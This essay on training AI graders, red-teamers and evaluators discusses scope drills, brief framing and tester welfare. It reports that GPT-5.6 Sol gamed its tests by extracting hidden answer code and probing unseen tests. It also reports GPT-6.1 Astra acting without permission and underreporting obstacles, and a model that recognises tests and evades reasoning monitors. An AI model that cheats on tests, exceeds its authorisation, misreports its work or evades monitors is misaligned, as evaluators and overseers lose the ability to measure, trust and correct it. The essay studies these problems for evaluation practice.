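High agreement shows that graders apply the same standard, but not that the standard is right or that they have noticed everything. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Markers would agree on nearly every score but learn little about how well the pupils write.

Graders may make the same mistake. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged at least six tasks that the paper's reviewers considered sound. A team that used each model to check the other would have accepted those flags. The reviewers may also have been wrong about some of these tasks. Sonnet 4.5 flagged every task that Amazon's team had flagged, including four that the reviewers passed, so a second group of people agreed with the model on those four. If a trainer treated one expert's labels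 as the truth, trainees would all learn that expert's mistakes and still agree closely with one another. Before a team uses an expert's labels as the answer key, a second expert should label the same transcripts independently, and the team should leave out any case that the two cannot settle.

The rubric may also leave out the harm that matters. If graders only mark whether the model refused, they will agree almost perfectly, and a model that refuses every question about suicide would get an excellent score, although Anthropic regards turning away a user in crisis as a failure. Graders who mark one answer at a time can miss a harm that builds over a conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless by itself. Anthropic therefore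 has graders assess the whole conversation, and the model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

More practice with the same rubric won't reveal what the rubric omits. Trainees should sometimes read a few transcripts without the rubric and write down anything that would worry them if a real customer were involved. If several of them note something the rubric doesn't cover, the trainer should change the rubric.

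Fatigue is hardest to detect when problems are rare. A person who has read 200 clean transcripts in a row has little reason to expect a fault in the next and may start to skim. If a colleague does the same, their verdicts will match. Two readers who flag nothing in 1,000 transcripts agree 100% of the time, but kappa cannot be calculated because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

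Seeded faults are the best protection here because they measure attention and because readers who expect to find something have a reason to keep looking. But measuring any one person's miss rate this way takes a long time. Someone who reads 40 transcripts a week, two of them with a planted fault, would have to find 59 faults in a row, over about 30 weeks, to show a miss rate below 5%. A sudden change shows up much sooner. If a reader who has found 20 faults in a row misses three in two weeks, the trainer should ask what has changed, and a colleague should reread that reader's recent transcripts.

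## Training red-teamers

Red-teamers have to cause failures themselves, whereas graders and transcript readers judge what a model has already done. The most valuable failures red-teamers find may be ones that nobody thought to list. A trainer can drill most of the other work, such as staying within scope, covering the known harms and keeping records. Searching for unlisted failures is harder to teach, and a team's instructions can affect what it finds.

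### Parts of the work that suit drills

Training starts with scope, because a tester who strays outside it can harm real people. The trainer can give the trainee a scope document and 20 proposed actions to mark "allowed", "forbidden" or "ask". For example, a tester may have permission to question a shop's chatbot, but not to read on if the chatbot displays another customer's orders. The trainer knows the answers beforehand, so the pass mark can be as strict as the one for the isolation check.

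*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team decides what to test when covering known harms. The team starts from the harm a product could do in its actual setting and works back to the ways someone could cause it. A model that summarises patient records therefore gets more attention than the same model used for creative writing. The team also acts as users who mean no harm, and it skips tests that depend on an ability the model lacks.

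A trainee can lay out the possible tests in a grid. Twelve kinds of harm, three kinds of user and four languages make 144 combinations, which would take 24 hours to test at ten minutes each. Few teams have that long for a first pass, so the trainee has to choose which combinations to test and record which ones were left out.

Without such a grid, novices mostly test the uses they hope for. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, followed 87 university educators who built 214 chatbots during an online course on AI. Real users later tried some of the chatbots, and the builders' own tests had missed 74% of those users' adversarial behaviour. The course taught people to evaluate a chatbot's answers, not to red-team it, so the figure is best read as a baseline before red-team training. A trainer with similar user logs can add each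 missed behaviour to the grid.

Good records depend partly on the form testers fill in. In the same course, educators had a template for writing a chatbot's instructions. It had slots for a role, context and a sequence of steps, and each of these appeared in 87% to 90% of the chatbots. Two techniques that the course taught but the template had no slot for appeared in 31% and 2%. But many people left the template's stock wording unchanged, and 13% of the instructions still had blanks. A red-team form should therefore have no default answers, and the software should reject empty fields. Microsoft's team describes each finding by the system, the person the tester was playing, the steps taken, the weakness and the impact. These would be sensible fields for the form.

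A colleague tests a record by trying to reproduce the failure from it without asking the tester anything. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one unsuccessful attempt doesn't mean the record is bad. If a failure occurs half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

Trainees need the same calibration for severity ratings as for grading, and they need to rehearse stop conditions. For example, partway through an exercise, the practice system displays what looks like a real person's medical record, and the trainee has to stop, save the evidence and call the person named in the scope. Trainees who look further to confirm the record is real fail the exercise, even if curiosity makes them good at the rest of the job.

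Testers also need to be able to stop testing for their own sake. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of pornographic output to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

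Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, suggest preparing new testers with collections of harmful material graded by severity. They also imagine software that redraws a distressing image in an artistic style, so that a tester can still identify the content. They have not tested whether either idea protects anyone. Without waiting for studies, a manager can describe the material before anyone agrees to the work, limit the length of sessions, name a counsellor, and let people leave a session without giving a reason. Trainees should practise leaving a session on the first day, with harmless material, so that nobody has to be the first to do it.

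### Failures that nobody has listed

To run a drill, the trainer must already know the answer. Benchmarks have the same limit, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, because they measure harms that people have already defined. When a model gains a new ability, Microsoft's red team may have to work out what harm that ability could do before anyone can write a test. For instance, the team asked how criminals might use models that were more persuasive than earlier chatbots.

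*Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop that introduced safety staff, campaigners, academics and regulators to red-teaming. The organisers gave participants instructions and sample inputs, and had them role-play conversations with a virtual therapist and a history tutor. One participant told the tutor that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, and the model repeated this as fact later in the conversation. The models refused openly harmful requests but missed dangers that were clear only from what the user had said earlier. When participants switched from English to Spanish, models that had kept to appropriate boundaries gave unsolicited advice on infidelity.

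Some of the problems found in the workshop did not match any risk that companies normally track, so a team working through a corporate list might have seen the same answers and recorded nothing. But the workshop had no comparison group and the article does not count the failures, so it cannot show whether the role-play, the sample inputs or the mix of people led to these findings.

A trainer can come close to this by using old failures that the trainee has not heard of. This tests whether the trainee can rediscover a failure, which is easier than recognising a new kind of harm because the trainer has already decided that the failure counts as harm. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to finding flaws in models. They want teams to ask, before anyone builds the product, what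 they did or failed to do that could cause a failure in the real world. The US Army has taught officers to challenge assumptions in this way at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, but Majumdar and colleagues give no evidence of how well the graduates perform.

Choosing testers who differ from one another may help more than giving similar testers more training. Suppose each of four testers has a 20% chance of finding a particular unlisted failure. The team has a 59% chance of finding it if their chances are independent, but only about 20% if they all think alike and try the same things. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends choosing testers with varied backgrounds and expertise for this reason, and adding members of the public to widen the range of risks that experts test.

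### How instructions change the results

The instructions that organisers give testers, often called the brief, may narrow the search before it starts. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined how much the wording of a brief matters in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated ones, and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, examples, definitions of harm, time limits and pay. Time limits for human testers ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

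They then took five briefs that organisations had written for human testers and had an AI model rewrite each one for three domains of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds), at three levels of detail. The broadest level named only the domain (such as physical harm), the middle level named a part of it (such as loss of life), and the narrowest added one specific harm. An AI model acting as the tester wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 resulting briefs, and the researchers tried them on five models, including the one that had written them. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results, and another AI model judged whether each had succeeded.

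| Feature of the brief | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Level of detail: broad, middle, narrow | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: with, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

All four differences were statistically significant, and the main patterns held when the work was repeated with a more capable commercial model. But the averages for detail combine opposite trends. Narrower briefs did worse for harm to autonomy (falling from 19.2% to 15.3%) and physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%), while the narrowest brief did best for psychological harm, at 22.7%.

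The results for domain and level of detail are experimental, because the researchers set those features themselves. The results for length, examples and definitions are weaker, because those features came with the original briefs. Only Anthropic's and UK AISI's briefs had examples, and only Meta's and UK AISI's defined harm. If each brief produced about the same number of usable attempts, the averages imply that attempts using Anthropic's brief succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those using Meta's. Any other difference between those two briefs could account for much of the results for both examples and definitions. For instance, Meta's brief, unlike Anthropic's, put some limits on what testers could do.

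Anthropic's brief also shows how loose early exercises were. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues used it to ask online workers to make a chatbot "behave badly". They suggested a few topics and let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions substantially affect the outcome of an exercise, but the effects are fairly modest. A typical change of domain multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of the model under attack. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. The four features in the table together explained about 6% of the variation between attempts, and adding the domain, the original brief and the model under attack raised this to only 10%.

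The simulation involved no people, so some of the effects may not occur with human testers. The researchers suggest that a formal definition of harm made the simulated testers more likely to refuse. A human tester would not refuse for that reason, and might work better knowing what to look for. People may also skim a long brief, get bored after 30 attempts or copy the examples, and the simulation could not measure any of these effects.

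Effects that come from the model under attack are more likely to carry over to human testers. Against GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded of the five models, 13.9% of the attacks from broad briefs on physical harm succeeded, but only about 5% of those from more detailed briefs did, probably because naming a dangerous topic outright triggered its safeguards. People who name the same topic should trigger the same safeguards. The study is a good reason to run the experiment with human testers, which Feffer and colleagues also want, but it shouldn't be used to decide how long a brief should be.

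### Writing a brief for a team

The success rate does not measure variety, so a tester who repeats one successful attack 20 times has a perfect rate but only one finding. The study therefore can't show whether a narrow brief makes testers miss other kinds of failure, although there are reasons to expect that it does. Feffer and colleagues cite experiments outside AI in which telling people to be creative helped them produce ideas, but the benefit depended on what else the instructions contained. They also cite work in which people who received more information produced less varied output.

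Ren and colleagues report an example of a narrow brief from their interviews. At a social media company, four testers each had a set of keywords that the company's chatbot must not use. When they met to coordinate, they talked only about the assigned keywords and had no wider goal to discuss. Such a team can test every word on the list and compare results from month to month, which an open-ended search can't do. But it will overlook a harmful comment that contains none of the words.

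A manager can get some of both by splitting the time. In the first half, everyone follows the same narrow brief and works through the grid. In the second, each tester gets a different open brief, such as "find something that would worry a parent", and writes down a few ideas before seeing anyone else's examples. The scope, stop conditions and record form stay the same throughout. Nobody has tested this arrangement. A team with only two days may have to choose between the two approaches. The narrow brief is better for checking whether a repair worked, while a product new to the market calls for more open searching.

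The report on an exercise should include the brief or, if publishing it would help attackers, a description of it. Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate cannot be interpreted without knowing what instructions the red-teamers had, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms nobody was asked to look for. A reader who sees "no serious findings on privacy" needs to know whether anyone was told to look for privacy problems.

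### How red-teamers learn, and what holds them back

Companies keep red-teaming confidential, so outsiders seldom see it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) therefore relies on 22 interviews. The researchers read participants' published datasets and papers beforehand, so that participants would be less likely to describe an idealised version of their work. Most of what is known about how red-teamers learn comes from accounts like these.

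The accounts suggest that people learn mainly on the job. More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had less than a year's experience. One began each day by reading about new AI systems and possible threats, then planned tests with colleagues, ran them and wrote up the results. Another had a manager who ruled out any approach already described online and told the testers to use their imaginations. The manager had good reason to want new approaches, but the testers had to work out for themselves how to find them.

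Working closely with developers teaches testers how a system works, but it can also narrow the range of faults they look for. One interviewee said that testers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. An organisation could have some testers start without a developer briefing and give them the technical details a few days later.

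Majumdar and colleagues cite research in which most red-teamers employed by companies also had limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical subjects. A short course won't make an engineer fluent in Spanish or familiar with family law, but it can teach the engineer to notice when a test needs someone who is. A team can keep a list of such people to call.

Better training does little for testers whose employer doesn't want to hear about serious problems. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red-teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious finding means expensive changes and a late release. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win. In another, testers showed they could reach the controls of a weather-forecasting system, and angry managers ordered them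 to stop. Some employers also understaffed their red teams. One government project set six junior testers against 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

These accounts come from 17 people in one country, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk. But the pressure they describe could arise wherever a release date matters. A company can reduce it by starting red-teaming earlier, as Ren and colleagues recommend, and by having testers report to someone who is not responsible for the launch. Otherwise, even a trainee who passes every drill may learn within a month to leave some findings unrecorded.

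### Automation and the testers' own skill

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft had too many products, with too many new kinds of risk, to test everything by hand. The company built a software tool called PyRIT, which its testers use heavily. It reports that PyRIT helps them find important weaknesses faster and cover more risks. Software can also repeat the same tests after every change to a model, a task people do badly because it is dull. Majumdar and colleagues, who want red-teaming to be much broader, agree that software could take over much of what is now called red-teaming.

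Zhang and colleagues accept that automation saves time and money, but worry that companies will treat human testers as a cost to minimise and neglect their expertise. They compare red-teaming with content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from online platforms. Platforms automated much of that work, and the remaining moderators had to work faster without more support, which contributed to high turnover. Moderators also developed knowledge of particular subjects, such as terrorism, that helped them make better decisions. If software makes all the routine attempts, new red-teamers may never get the practice they need to develop similar knowledge.

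This argument rests on an analogy. Zhang and colleagues do not measure red-teamers' skill with and without automation, and Microsoft does not report whether PyRIT has made its testers better or worse at working without it. Both groups want people and software to work together, and they differ mainly in what they fear losing. Trainers mainly need to know whether routine attempts teach people anything that helps with unusual ones. If they do, trainees should make many by hand before they get the tool; otherwise, the hours would be better spent on open searches.

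A trial could settle this by giving half the trainees the tool on the first day and the others after a month of manual work. Everyone would then test an unfamiliar product without the tool, and the researchers would count the different failures each person found.

Ren and colleagues report the views of 15 red-teamers on automated tools. Eleven hoped for good tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Those complaints may already be out of date, because UK AISI's testers have since used a coding agent to build their own attack software for GPT-5.5. One interviewee used ChatGPT to write variations on a few good examples he had chosen. His whole team adopted the method, and the red team, which had been outnumbered, began to lead the exercises. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that an expert write the original and software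 produce the variations.

Automation does not fully protect people from harmful material either. Feffer and colleagues ran their attacks entirely with software but still had to read a sample of the results, which included accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. Staff who review automated tests therefore need the same care as those who test by hand.

### A proposed training sequence

No team has tried the sequence proposed below. Trainees work by hand before they use the tool, in case the critics are right, and start the open search only once they can stay within scope and keep a usable record. All practice takes place on a sealed system with invented data.

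| Stage | What the trainee does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits | Sorts 20 actions by the scope document; meets three planted reasons to stop | No forbidden action marked "allowed"; stops all three times |
| 2. Known harms | Tests a practice product by hand, using a grid | Share of ten planted faults found; untested combinations recorded |
| 3. Records and severity | Writes up ten failures and rates them | Failures a colleague can reproduce from the record alone; agreement with experienced raters |
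| 4. Automation | Runs a tool on the same product and sorts its results | Real failures added to those found by hand; false alarms correctly rejected |
| 5. Open search | Explores an unfamiliar product under an open brief | Different failures that a second person confirms, especially any not on the list |
| 6. Supervised work | Joins a real exercise beside an experienced tester | Failures that the experienced tester finds in the same area and the trainee missed |

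Trainees should pass stage 1 only if they make no errors, since a single step outside the scope can do harm. For stages 2 to 4, the team can set pass marks after trying the exercises on its experienced staff. Stage 5 should have no pass mark, because a trainee may find nothing new in a sound product or five problems in a badly made one. The trainer should instead compare people who worked on the same product.

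Harmful material should start mild and become more severe only for trainees who agree to each increase. The organisation should be assessed on how many people stop a session, how many leave the work, and what they tell someone outside their line of management. If nobody ever stops a session, the trainer should ask whether people feel able to stop.

Overlap between testers gives a rough idea of how much an open search has missed. Suppose Tom and a colleague search the same product separately. He finds 12 failures and she finds ten, including four of his, so they have 18 between them. If all failures were equally easy to find, she would have found about the same share of his failures as of all failures. She found four of his 12, or a third, so her ten would be about a third of the total. The total would then be roughly 30, and the two of them would have missed about 12.

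The estimate is very uncertain with numbers this small, and it is probably too low because both testers find the easy failures. It also leaves out any failure that neither tester would have recognised as one. Adding a third tester with a different background and counting how many of that person's findings are new would give the trainer a better idea of what the first two miss.

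## Where training by procedure fails: tasks that need judgement

Three decisions matter at least as much as the isolation test, but people can't settle them by checking a server log: whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's ability, whether the model's cheating has spoiled a result, and whether a company should release the model. With experience, people get better at some such judgements but only become more confident at others. Research on expert intuition offers a way to tell these two kinds of judgement apart.

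### When experience makes intuition reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposite views of expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out and acted on it if they saw no problem, and this generally worked. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would do, but results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

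Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably relate to what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick, unequivocal feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Experts who make long-term political forecasts don't meet the first condition, and in a study by Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

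Feedback also has to be accurate. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment that teaches the wrong lesson "wicked".

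People's certainty is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because they feel confident when the evidence fits together, even if it is flimsy. Expertise is also patchy. Auditors, for example, can be skilled with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this, and that it is hard for professionals and their colleagues to see where the skill ends.

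### Applying the test to three decisions

Judging whether elicitation was adequate meets the first condition fairly well, because there are regular signs that the model could do better, such as broken tools, refusals, or a score that is still rising at the top of the budget. But the feedback is slow and one-sided. If another team later gets a much higher score, the evaluator learns that the first attempt fell short. If no team does, the evaluator can't tell whether the attempt was adequate or nobody tried to improve on it.

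Trainers can use old models to teach learners to judge how far an early score understates what a model can do. After many teams have spent a year testing a model, the best known score is a reasonable estimate of its ability. The trainer shows a learner the transcripts and score from an early run, asks how much higher the best result turned out to be, and then gives the answer. A learner could work through 30 such cases in a few days, which is probably more than most evaluators meet in years. The signs that a score is too low may change with newer models, particularly if a model underperforms on purpose, so the trainer has to keep adding cases.

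Evaluators can be trained to spot cheating, because when they suspect that a model tampered with a test, they can usually open the files and find out. They get no such feedback when they judge how the cheating affects the overall result, because nobody ever observes the model's true ability, so they never learn who was right. An evaluator who is excellent at spotting cheating therefore has no track record in judging its effect, but may feel just as sure of the answer.

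Release decisions meet neither condition. A company makes a few of them a year, each about a different model. Harm may take months to surface, and the company never sees what would have happened if it had made the opposite choice. If a release had a one in ten chance of causing a serious incident, nine times in ten there would be no such incident, and the people who approved the release would feel vindicated.

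### One model, three scores

A June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the second of those questions about cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

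The difficulty was cheating, or reward hacking, which METR detected at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its interim submissions to find out about tests it was not meant to see.

METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

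| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task 20 times. It solves the task honestly four times, fails honestly six times and cheats ten times. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success and 40% if those runs are excluded. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so this task is within the model's horizon only if the evaluator counts cheating as success.

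None of the three rules is neutral. Counting cheats as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as the same as doing the work, although finding one may take real skill. Leaving them out, which seems the fairest rule, removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, so the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

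An evaluator who followed the usual rule exactly would have reported 11.3 hours, and a colleague who checked every step would have agreed. The interval of 5 to 40 hours would have made the result look reasonably secure, even though it was calculated assuming that scoring rule and excludes both of the other estimates. Confirming that people followed the rule doesn't show whether it was the right rule for this model.

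METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, and believed from these that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This was probably the most sensible option available, but the scores came from the developer, and arguing from the trend assumes that the new model follows it, which is partly what the test was supposed to establish.

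The choice of rule on cheating matters much more for judging whether one model has crossed a danger threshold than for drawing a trend over several years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses how METR estimates the time people need for each task. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the time horizons take to double moved by less than 10% in every variation. Changing the rule on cheating, however, moved GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon by a factor of at least 24.

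A checklist cannot settle this kind of case, but it can help people recognise one. The team could agree on the defensible scoring rules before a run, calculate the result under each, and call a named person if the conclusions differ. Agreeing beforehand also makes it harder to pick the rule that gives a convenient answer.

### How a sound procedure stops working

Training by procedure most often fails because the model changes and the procedure doesn't. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and could conclude that the model was a low-risk step along the existing trend. If a model cheats in one run in 100, all three rules give nearly the same answer, so a team has no reason to argue about which to use. By November 2026 the problem had spread well beyond one model. METR's *AI R&D-relevant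 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

Teams can prepare for this by writing the conditions under which they adopted each rule next to it. For the scoring rule, these might be that cheating affects fewer than 5% of runs and that the estimate falls within the range of task lengths. When a new model doesn't meet one of these conditions, the evaluator knows that the rule needs to be reconsidered, even if the person who wrote it has left.

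People can also complete a form correctly and miss what is strange about the case. A form might ask whether someone reviewed the transcripts, marked cheating as failure and calculated an interval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, every answer would be yes, but the form would omit the most important finding. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case is abnormal as a sign of true expertise. They mention doctors who realise that a patient fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search. An empty box headed "Anything this form did not ask about" gives evaluators a place to record such observations. If everyone writes "nothing" for months, the trainer should plant something odd and see whether anyone mentions it.

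Third, people ignore rules that seem pointless to them. In *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) studied road maintenance crews, who break some rules despite heavy safety regulation. Even the best working practice could not control some of the risks involved, and people underestimated the known outcomes of others. An evaluator who feels certain that a failed check was a glitch will see the ban on retrying as bureaucracy, unless someone has explained how a second try can hide a fault.

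Explaining the reasons for a rule is not enough to make people follow it. *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry et al., 2018) found that people follow rules more when an organisation writes them down and is consistent about them. A manager who waives a rule once to meet a deadline may undo much of the effect of explaining it.

### Two views of what rules are for

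Safety researchers disagree about how free people should be to depart from rules. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews work on the subject since 1986 and finds two views. In the first, experts design rules from above as fixed and complete limits on workers' choices, and managers should suppress violations. In the second, rules grow out of local practice, and workers are experts whose competence is largely the ability to adapt rules to varying situations.

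Each view has a danger. Managers who hold the first may never hear that a rule doesn't work, because people who break it have reason to keep quiet. Under the second, each adaptation may be reasonable, but after a year nobody knows what the team does. Hale and Borys try to combine parts of both, and propose a way of managing rules centred on monitoring and adapting them.

For evaluators, the choice could depend on whether a mistaken departure from the procedure can be undone. Someone who ignores the stop rule in an isolation test may let an agent reach a real company, which nobody can undo. The first view suits such a rule, so people follow it and argue for changing it later. Mistakes in scoring can be corrected, because the transcripts remain and anyone can score them again. An evaluator who thinks the usual treatment of cheating is wrong for a model can therefore use another, provided that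 the report gives the results under both treatments and the reason for the change.

### When a formula beats an expert

Advocates of structured rules have a good reply. Experts who depart from a rule usually believe they have seen something it leaves out, but in many fields they would have done better to follow it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the professionals had.

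Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 such comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. By Kahneman and Klein's count, formulas did better in 63 of them, professionals did better in eight, and there was no difference in 65. On average, the formulas were only about 10% more accurate.

Consistency accounts for much of the advantage. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models had no information that the clinicians lacked, but they gave the same answer every time they got the same scores, which people don't always do.

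Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for a useful formula: a trustworthy list of things to measure, a reliable outcome to predict, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and circumstances that are unlikely to change soon. In AI evaluation, deciding which of 10,000 transcripts a person should read meets most of these. The cases are similar, a reader can confirm each verdict, and a formula built from an expert's own past decisions might well beat that expert late in the day. The last condition is the least likely to hold, so the team would have to retest the formula whenever a new model arrived.

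Meehl's formulas predict an outcome that somebody has already defined, such as whether a patient returns to hospital. The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating is about what should count as success, and data on past runs cannot settle that. Release decisions have no agreed outcome to predict either, and there are too few similar cases to build a formula from.

Even so, people can get some of the benefit of structure without a formula if they collect the facts in a disciplined way before using their intuition. Kahneman describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) how he redesigned the army's interviews of recruits. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before going on to the next. They complained that this turned them into robots, so he let them end with an intuitive overall rating. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better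 than the old interviews had, and the intuitive rating did about as well as the sum.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

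The same model was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks. Jain said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off. An agent has to persist through some obstacles to be useful, but one that never gives up may take unauthorised actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that the right balance remains difficult to find. A written limit on unauthorised actions would have made the decision easier to check, but somebody would still have had to choose the limit.

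The next release shows how hard such a bar is to see from outside. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the new model fails more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles it met when it reports on its work. That resembles one of the two reasons for holding back 6.1. The problem may have been much milder this time, or the company may have given more weight to the model's strengths. The public can't tell which, and neither could a new member of staff who had only the two verdicts to learn from.

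Rules determine only part of the decision about how much to restrict a model. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the threshold that OpenAI calls Critical for hacking ability, and the company tightened the model's default limits on risky requests. But the threshold did not specify how strict those limits should be. According to Infobae, OpenAI admits that they hamper some legitimate security research.

A low rate of misbehaviour in tests can also be a warning sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because worse tendencies would then probably be noticed too. It added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in later tests by the startup Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in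 the scoring in only 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

The low rate may mean that OpenAI fixed the problem, that the model behaves well when it recognises a test, or both. A reviewer who learned from earlier models that less cheating means a safer model could be like the typhoid doctor, with every new result seeming to confirm a false belief.

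Since nobody can acquire a reliable instinct for releases, companies should structure the decision. Each person with a vote could rate the evidence separately on scope, honesty and safeguards, in writing, before hearing anyone else's view. They could then hold what Klein calls a premortem, in which the group imagines that it released the model and the result was a disaster. Everyone has two minutes to write down why. The leader reads out one reason first, then the others take turns. People find more faults in a plan when someone tells them it has failed, and the exercise lets a junior colleague raise a doubt without appearing disloyal.

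### Training that goes beyond procedure

The newborn unit is an encouraging example of turning intuition into lessons. The nurses could not at first explain how they recognised an infection. Researchers asked them about particular babies and found a range of signs, including some missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. They checked the signs with nurses at another hospital and wrote a course for newcomers. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely, but that doesn't show that nurses who took it catch more infections.

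Klein's training method, ShadowBox, lets people compare their thinking with that of experts who are not in the room. Learners read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options and write down their reasons, then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. Klein and Borders (2016) tested it on American soldiers and marines, and in one evaluation about half a day of training brought learners' rankings roughly a quarter closer to the experts'.

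The GPT-5.6 Sol result would make a good scenario. Learners would see the three estimates without METR's conclusion and rank four options: report the usual figure, report all three, rerun the tests with clearer instructions against cheating, or abandon the measurement. Discussing their reasons is likely to teach them more than the ranking. But the trials measured agreement with experts, and experts who get no feedback may agree on something false. The method therefore suits elicitation and spotting cheating much better than release decisions, where it might only pass on a company's habits.

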